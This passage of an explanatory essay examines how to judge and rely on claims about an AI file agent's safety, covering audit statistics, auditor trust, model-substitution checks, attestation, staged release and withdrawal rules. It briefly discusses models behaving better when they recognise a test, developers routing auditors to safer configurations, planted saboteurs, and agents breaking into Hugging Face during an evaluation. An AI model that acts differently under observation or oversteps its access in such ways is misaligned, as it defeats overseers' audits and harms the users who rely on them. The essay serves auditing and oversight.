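This is just enough to justify relying on the claim. If a more lenient audit also passes 95% of sound agents but passes 60% of unsound ones, 180 unsound agents get through, and the probability is only

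665 / (665 + 180) ≈ 0.79

The company should not rely on the claim after a pass from the lenient auditor, although the two auditors' reports might look identical. The audits differ in how often they pass bad agents, which can't be determined from a report on one agent. A failure lowers the probability to about 0.13 after the careful audit and 0.23 after the lenient one.

#### When a second audit helps

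If the company orders a second careful audit whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 632 of the 665 sound agents that passed will pass again, as will 12 of the 60 unsound ones. The probability that an agent that passes both audits is sound rises to 632 / 644, or about 0.98.

If the second auditor has the same blind spots and reaches the same verdict on every agent, the same 725 agents pass and the probability stays at 0.92. The company has then paid for a second audit that adds no evidence. Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the second audit catches half of the 60 unsound agents that the first one missed, the probability after two passes is about 0.95.

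A lenient second audit can therefore be more informative than a careful one if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its errors are independent of the first auditor's, passing even the audit that passes 60% of unsound agents would raise the probability that the agent is sound from 0.92 to about 0.95. A company that has already commissioned 300,000 tests may learn more from briefly checking other customers' backup records than from another 300,000 tests of the same kind.

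Two audits can share a blind spot if they use the same test tasks, the same language model as a grader, or logs from the same developer. The same problem can arise within one safety case. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 examined eight ways in which the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR thought the arguments about three of them were weaker because they all relied on the alignment assessment. A gap in that assessment would weaken all three arguments at once. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment case, which provides little independent evidence about whether Claude models conceal things.

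### Where the numbers come from

The starting probability of 0.7 could come from the record of similar claims. But if that record contains only ten claims, seven of them true, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. If the careful auditor then passes the new claim, the probability that it is true could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98.

The share of unsound agents that an audit passes is harder to estimate. The test of 300,000 tasks would pass at most 5% of them if it worked as planned. The 20% figure allows for problems which that calculation leaves out, such as missed deletions, unfamiliar tasks and agents that behave better when tested. Measuring the share requires running the audit on agents with deliberately planted flaws.

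If the auditor passes four out of 20 flawed agents, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. The probability after a pass could then be as low as 0.83 or as high as 0.97. Existing experiments are smaller or less encouraging. In a trial of Anthropic's pre-release audit, a researcher caught all three planted saboteurs, but with only three cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, even with its best tool. Both experiments also concern hidden behaviour rather than deleted files.

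An auditor's past verdicts on real products could help fill this gap if someone compared them with what happened after release. Such a record takes years to build, and it is biased if customers report only the failures they notice.

#### Whether such numbers mislead

One may object that the inputs are made up. Nobody measured the 0.7 or the 20%, but the result's two decimal places make it look like a measurement. A manager who sees "0.92" next to a threshold of 0.9 may approve the agent without asking where either number came from, and a vendor who knows the threshold can adjust the inputs until the result exceeds it.

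The objection is right about the decimals, but avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Calling a risk "very low" is also an estimate, and a harder one to challenge. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claims. Even engineers with decades of data use rough figures. Bloomfield and Rushby attach failure rates to "weak", "modest" and "strong" assurance, and describe the allocations as speculative.

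The calculation is most useful for finding out what would change the company's decision. With the other inputs fixed, the careful audit no longer justifies reliance if the starting probability is below about 0.65, or if the auditor passes more than about 25% of unsound agents. With evidence from only 20 planted flaws, the second figure could easily be above 25%, so the company doesn't yet know whether the claim clears its threshold. Showing that a rate of around 20% is below 25% would take a few hundred flawed agents, which is probably more than anyone will pay for. Reducing the possible loss would be cheaper. If backups cut it from nine times the gain to three times, the threshold falls to 0.75, and the claim passes even at the pessimistic estimate of 0.83.

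### People who cannot read an audit

Most people who depend on an AI system will never do this calculation, and they couldn't assess its inputs if they tried. They have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, published in 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

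- the arguments that the experts offer for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' past records.

A novice can sometimes judge an argument without understanding the subject. They don't need to know how a language model works to see that "0 of 16" is misleading if five people first gave a different answer. More often, the novice can only observe which expert answers the other's objections and which avoids them. This is weaker evidence, because a fluent speaker with a bad case may do well.

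Experts who agree may share the same blind spots. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Similarly, ten news sites that repeat an auditor's press release provide no more evidence than the press release itself.

Goldman thinks a good track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check one without already knowing the right answers, because some claims that only an expert can assess today are ones anyone will be able to check later. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when predicted, even if they couldn't have calculated the date. Similarly, if an auditor forecasts that a firm with 200 users will have at most ten incidents of lost files next year, the firm can count them. This doesn't work for forecasts about catastrophes, because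 if none happens, an auditor who put the risk at one in a million and one who put it at one in 100 will both appear to have been right.

Secrecy can put even specialists in the novice's position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outside scientists can see from the table what is missing, but they still have to decide whether to believe METR.

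The review of the same company's misalignment case had different limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic removed nothing, but that they had seen only its internal report and that it could have vetoed their review. A novice can understand both limits, which are a good reason to give the review less weight than a full investigation.

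Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks outside scientists will usually have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication makes it easier to tell competent evaluators from those who are too friendly to the developer. It would also help novices indirectly, because other experts could expose bad work for them. Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. That seems right for claims about catastrophic risk, though a claim about deleted files can be precise enough to check now.

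### Whether labels produce the right amount of trust

A label such as "independently certified" spares people the effort of weighing the evidence, and it seems to increase their trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in which labels raised both trust in AI and willingness to use it, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. But the participants judged descriptions of scenarios rather than working systems, so the survey can't show whether people would trust a good system more than a bad one with the same label. In interviews, people thought labels could ease their concerns about privacy more readily than their doubts about how well a system performs.

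People adjust their trust when they can see how a system performs. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments in which participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

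Users can learn from experience that a label is misleading only if failures are common enough to notice. Even if the file agent failed at ten times the claimed limit, someone who gives it 5,000 tasks a year would have only a 39% chance of losing a file in the first year, so most users would see nothing wrong. When failures are rare, people will base their trust on the label, so whether that trust is justified depends on how well the label reflects quality.

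Products with a trust label are sometimes less trustworthy than those without one. Benjamin Edelman's 2011 paper *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. The paper studied websites rather than AI systems, but a lax AI certificate would attract the same kind of applicant. Before relying on a label, a novice should find out whether any product has ever failed to get it.

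### A checklist for relying on a claim

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose judging each use of an AI system on six points: whether the use is within the approved area, whether someone can check the outputs, whether anyone monitors for failures, who is accountable, whether affected people can appeal, and whether someone can withdraw the system. The weakest point decides the result, so a system that satisfies five of the six gets no approval, although it would score 83% on a simple average. This rule is sensible because good monitoring is useless if nobody has the power to act on it. However, the score records only whether each safeguard exists and is adequately documented, so a company with good paperwork could pass even if its practice is poor.

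The checklist below applies the same rule to a behavioural claim. The answer furthest to the right determines the verdict. Partial reliance means using the system only where the possible loss is small, for example because there are backups or the system has narrower permissions.

| Question | Reasonable | Partial | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim fit the intended use? | It gives a rate for this version and these tasks | It covers only some of the tasks | It says only that the system is "safe" |
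| Is the claim probable enough? | It clears the threshold even on pessimistic inputs | It clears the threshold only on some plausible inputs | Nobody has asked |
| What could defeat the evidence? | A critic has looked, and the serious defeaters have answers | Some serious defeaters remain open | Nobody has looked |
| Who vouches for it? | Independent auditors with a record of catching bad systems | A competent auditor with limited access or no known record | The seller, or a label that no product has failed to get |
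| What happens if it is wrong? | Someone will notice and can stop the system | The loss is limited, but people may notice late | No result would change the decision |

For the company with one careful audit, the second row gives "partial" because the probability could be as low as 0.83, below the 0.9 threshold. The company could let the agent tidy folders that have backups and keep it out of the others until independent evidence is available.

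## Keeping the verdict valid as the system and its use change

The company that lets the file agent tidy its backed-up folders has evidence about one version of the agent on one set of tasks. The evidence is useful only if the company runs that version, and it goes out of date as the developer changes the product and employees give the agent new kinds of tasks.

### Whether people use the system that the auditor tested

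Before the US elections of November 2026, researchers asked seven AI products questions that voters commonly ask. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date, compared with one in ten from ChatGPT.

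Anthropic replied that part of the research used its API, the interface for outside programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. McQue (2026) reported the dispute for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises both replies.

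The testers ran their comparison internally, and whether it could reliably detect a difference depends on how many answers they graded. Suppose Claude's true error rate is 33% through the API and 20% on the web. The testers would need about 170 graded answers from each interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 from each, they would have about a one in three chance, and could easily conclude that the two were comparable. If the web rate were 30%, they would need about 3,000 from each for the same 80% chance.

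Anthropic's objection is plausible, because companies have said for years that their chatbots and APIs differ. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman dismissed a similar test as "meaningless" because it did not match what people normally see. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic had said it would add its election safeguards to the chatbot first and perhaps to the API later. A Proof News reporter also got three different answers from one Claude model, depending on the interface.

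The objection limits the finding but doesn't refute it, because other companies build products on the API, and their customers get whatever safeguards those companies add. Anthropic had published its own test, in which two Claude models searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. The test measured how often the models searched, so their answers could still have been wrong.

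An auditor can prevent this kind of dispute by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day, hiding from the graders which interface gave each answer, and publishing both error rates.

### When the tested product is the real one and still misleads

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the classic case of a product that behaved differently when tested. Between 2009 and 2015, the company sold about 11 million cars with software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

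The cars that inspectors tested had the same software as the cars in the showrooms, so comparing them would have found nothing wrong. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by routing requests from accounts it recognises as an auditor's to a more careful configuration. A model that can recognise a test might behave more carefully during it even if the developer does nothing.

An auditor can apply the West Virginia method to AI by running part of the test through ordinary customer accounts, at times the developer doesn't know, and comparing the results with those from the official test.

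### Comparing the outputs of two services

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, and *KBF* (2026) notes that the price gap between flagship and budget models gives resellers a reason to silently substitute a budget model for a flagship one. A customer can test for this by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's as much as answers from a single source resemble each other.

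*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. For eleven services, the answers were statistically different. A provider may have compressed the model to save money or added a watermark to its text, so a difference need not mean fraud.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another version, by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, their version takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the trusted copy, scores each answer by how well the trusted copy predicts it, and ranks the service's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

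These checks have become cheap. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could use a few hundred requests, costing a few cents in API charges, to detect a service that sent 10% of requests to a different model. Its false alarms stayed within the planned limit on all 26 honest services tested, even though honest providers run the same model in many different ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) goes further and estimates, from the returned text alone, what fraction of requests a service has rerouted.

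For a model whose weights are secret, however, the only trusted copy may be the developer's own API. The comparison can then expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. It can also miss small changes that matter. A test designed to detect 10% substitution could miss a service that sends 5% of the file agent's tasks to a cheaper model. If that model wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 tasks, the substitution alone causes five failures per 100,000 tasks, five times the claimed limit.

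### Attestation and cryptographic proof

A secure enclave can establish which model was tested, as well as keep the model's weights private during an audit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype they built in *Attestable Audits*.

1. The developer loads the encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
2. The enclave computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and runs the test.
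3. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes, using a key that nobody can extract, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software checks the model's hash against the log and refuses to run if they differ.

The prototype used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with $0.12 and 202 tokens a second on an ordinary graphics processor. If each of the file agent's 300,000 test tasks used 10,000 tokens, the test would cost $174,000 instead of $3,600 and take one enclave 52 years. Most of the overhead comes from running the model on general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with secure features to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, although in 2025 these processors could not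 yet be combined to hold a larger model.

Attestation also requires everyone to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each result, it computes a proof that the result came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof within seconds.

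Producing the proof takes the most resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the resources that many systems need, starting with zkLLM, published in 2024. Among the newer systems, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests models on inputs chosen by the auditor, and *Sable* (2026) handles a larger model but doesn't yet hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves claims about live API responses.

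| System | Size of model | What it proves | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, or 0.39 per token |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | The model reaches a claimed value on 512 tokens that the auditor chose | 131 seconds, or 0.26 per token |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | Every step of the computation, including rounding | About 0.02 seconds per token |
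| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | A random sample of the computation behind one response | 450 seconds |

Proving has clearly become faster, though the times are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's system, Attestable, with a reported speed of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces proving time much further by proving only parts of the computation, under weaker assumptions.

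*zkLLMPoT* comes closest to proving that a particular model got a particular score. The developer makes the commitment once and can reuse it in later audits. Each test input takes 131 seconds, so 1,000 inputs would take about 36 hours on one processor, and 300,000 would take about 15 months. But the score is the quantity that training tries to improve. To prove a refusal rate, the developer would also have to prove that the grading was correct.

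At the default setting of Song's system, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The proof also doesn't cover whether the results returned by outside tools are true, so it could show that the model requested a file deletion but not what happened to the file.

Neither technique would have caught Volkswagen, because its software would have produced the same valid hash in the laboratory and on the road. The techniques can confirm which system was tested, but the auditor still has to judge whether the test was any good. For now, a buyer of the file agent will probably get better value from a contract that requires notice of every change, along with occasional output comparisons.

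### Which changes void a finding

The file-deletion claim expires when the developer changes any part of the system. This is the safest rule, but some developers change something every week and would never have a valid audit under it. Brundage and colleagues also think a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to lapse automatically when an assumption it depends on stops being true. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance, at regular intervals, review the system after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor what changes quickly, such as the API's behaviour.

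For the file agent, a workable version might look like this.

| Change | Effect on the finding | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Void | The whole test |
| New system prompt | Void until checked | A random sample of tasks, plus those the new wording could affect |
| New tool or broader permissions | Void for tasks that can use them | Tests of those tasks |
| Narrower permissions | Stands where the agent would have acted the same | Only the tasks the new limit would have interrupted |
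| New kinds of user or task | Stands for the old tasks only | A sample of the new tasks |
| Compressed weights or new hardware | Suspended | An output comparison, then a full test if the outputs differ |

A change to the system prompt can be reason enough to void a finding. In Anthropic's refusal test for version 5.1, the failure rate was about eleven times as high without claude.ai's system prompt as with it.

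A finding also needs an end date, because some changes go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that such a change makes the claim false. The company needed the claim to be more than 90% likely to be true. After one careful audit the probability was 92%, which would fall below that threshold in about a month. After two careful audits with unrelated errors it was 98%, which would stay above the threshold for about four months. If the company uses backups to lower the threshold to 75%, even the finding from a single audit would last about ten months. The 2% is a guess, but an auditor who retests old findings can replace it with a measured rate.

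### What can be reused after a change

Repeating 300,000 tasks after every change would be wasteful if the change affects only a few of them. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much can be established about a changed agent from its old records. In the paper's main example, the change is the addition of a gate that blocks any action a second model scores as too risky.

The deployer replays each recorded task under the new rule up to the first action that the gate would have blocked. If the gate would have blocked nothing, the old result stands. If the block would have ended the task, the deployer can count what happened before it and decide how to value an unfinished task. If the gate would have let the agent try again, the old record is not usable past that point, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

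Checking whether a new gate would have prevented past harm requires a record of when the harm occurred. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate blocks anything above 0.94, so it would have ended the task at the third action. If the log records only that the agent did some harm during the task, nobody can tell whether the harm came before that action. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the timing of harm raised the highest harm rate that the deployer had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

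Zhao and colleagues tested two gates that let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 tasks was not enough to decide whether to adopt either. The researchers then restored the saved state of each blocked task and reran it from that point. This led to the same decisions as a live trial, with half as many calls to the agent.

Suppose the file agent completed its 300,000 tasks without a failure, and a new gate would have blocked something in 6,000 of them. The other 294,000 results still count. Without rerunning the 6,000, the auditor would have to allow for a failure in every one, or 2% of all tasks, which is too many for the old record to support this claim. If the auditor reruns them and none fails, the whole record remains valid, with a fiftieth of the work of repeating all 300,000 tasks.

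Auditors can reuse much less of their earlier testing when the model's weights change. If the new model chooses the same action as the old one 99% of the time, it will repeat a 50-action task exactly in only about 61% of runs, and any new failures will be among the other 39%.

The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't know about the gate. When the researchers told the agent about the gate in its instructions, the old records no longer predicted its behaviour correctly.

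After repairing a failure, the developer will want to discard the faulty version's record and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 argument by Littlewood and Wright for keeping that record and assuming that the repair made no difference. If the file agent fails at task 10,000, starting again requires 300,000 clean tasks, while counting the failure requires 474,000 tasks in total, 464,000 of them after the repair. If the failure comes after about task 174,000, starting again requires more additional tasks than keeping the record. A cautious auditor would use whichever rule requires more.

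### Letting exposure grow with the record

Even a good test leaves doubts that only real use can resolve, but those doubts are also a reason not to release the system. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem. Developers usually deal with it by releasing to a few users first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Strigini and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). They make each stage of release depend on a cautious prediction based on the system's record so far, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

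The prediction uses conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody really has. In the conservative version, the assessor states only part of this, such as 90% confidence that the agent will never fail, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits Strigini and Povyakalo with proving that the worst case can take a form in which only two failure rates are possible.

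Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 900 never fail and 100 are bad, all with the same failure rate. Each has to complete 10,000 tasks without a failure before it may go on to another 10,000. If the bad agents fail often, almost none will reach the second stage. If they fail very rarely, almost none will fail during it. The risk is highest in between, at about seven failures per 100,000 tasks. At that rate, 49 of the 100 bad agents reach the second stage and 25 of them fail in it. The chance that an agent in the second stage fails is therefore at most

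25 / (900 + 49) ≈ 2.6%

This limit depends only on the size of the new stage relative to the record. A developer that accepts a 2.6% risk per stage can double the total each time, growing from 10,000 tasks to 10 million in ten stages. Going from a record of 10,000 tasks to a stage of 100,000 would carry a risk of up to 7.3%.

Much of the reassurance comes from starting with 90% confidence that the agent never fails. With 50% confidence, the risk of the first doubling could be as high as 17%. It is also hard to believe that a language model never fails. Suppose each of the 900 good agents fails on average once in 10 million tasks. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a stage of 10,000 tasks, but in a stage of 5 million, 39% of the good agents would fail at least once. Beyond about a million tasks, the developer can't expect zero failures, so it needs a rule that allows a certain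 number.

The calculation also treats the tasks as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if the assessor doubts this, conservative confidence in the system can rise at first as clean tests accumulate, then peak and fall towards zero. A very long perfect record may begin to seem like evidence that the results depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that clean tests can't undermine confidence in this way if the system might be entirely free of faults. A simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be, but few people would say the same of a language model.

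### Staged releases in practice

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has expanded one city at a time. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) put its total mileage at over 20 million, mostly with a person ready to take over. Waymo's published figures cover 127 million driverless miles to September 2025. By the company's own comparison, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

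This is strong evidence about serious injuries on the kinds of road where Waymo collected it, but weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. The US has about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the zero-failure bound it would take about 250 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car has a lower death rate. Good averages can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software to fix this.

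AI developers also stage releases by choosing who gets the system. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, and a less clear one in its ability to find them. The selected organisations used the model to secure their own software, which gave defenders a head start. But they don't behave like criminals, so their experience provides little evidence about misuse. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. That model also had extra safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and only attackers could test those safeguards properly.

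OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Early reviews make sense because a model can do harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

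Staff are still unusual users, and the first people to try the file agent will probably be enthusiasts who keep backups and write clear instructions. If the agent causes them no trouble, that is weak evidence that it will cause none in an office where six people share one folder and nobody remembers who owns which draft. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing each group at random from the people who will eventually use the product.

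Each stage also has to last longer than people take to notice failures. If they typically notice an overwritten file after two months, a two-week stage will appear free of this failure however often it happens.

Staging is unsuitable for some claims. It limits harm by limiting the number of failures, which works when the damage from each failure is bounded. If one failure could help someone make a biological weapon, a stage with a 2.6% risk of failure is far too dangerous, however few people take part. The evidence for such a claim has to come before anyone outside the developer's control can use the system.

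### When to withdraw trust

A deployer that sets its stopping rules in advance should also decide who has the authority to apply them, because people who have come to depend on a system tend to find reasons to keep using it. For the file agent, the rules could be:

- Suspend the agent immediately if the version in use is not the one the auditor tested, or if the developer can't establish which version it is.
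- Suspend it if there are four or more wrongful deletions in a month.
- Suspend it after a single failure that backups cannot repair.
- Restrict the agent instead of suspending it if the fault affects only one kind of task, such as work in shared folders, and someone has confirmed this.
- Stop relying on the claim on its end date unless someone has renewed the finding.

An alarm threshold of four failures a month suits a firm whose staff give the agent a million tasks a year, or about 83,000 a month. An agent exactly at the claimed limit would fail four or more times in only about 1% of months, so there would be few false alarms. The firm would have a 97% chance of catching an agent with ten times that failure rate in the first month, provided that its weekly comparison with its backups finds every deletion.

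How far the distrust should spread depends on why the claim failed. If the auditor's grader missed overwritten files, the firm should doubt other results from that grader but has no new reason to doubt the developer's honesty. If the developer sent the auditor a more careful version than it sold, the firm should stop relying on anything it had accepted on the developer's word, including claims about other products. Volkswagen's cheating concerned nitrogen oxides, but it gave regulators good reason to recheck any other claim from the company that they had not tested themselves.

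To restore trust after a failure, the firm needs to do more than repair the agent and apologise. It should return the agent to an early stage of release, keep the failure in the record, and expand the agent's use again only as new evidence comes in.
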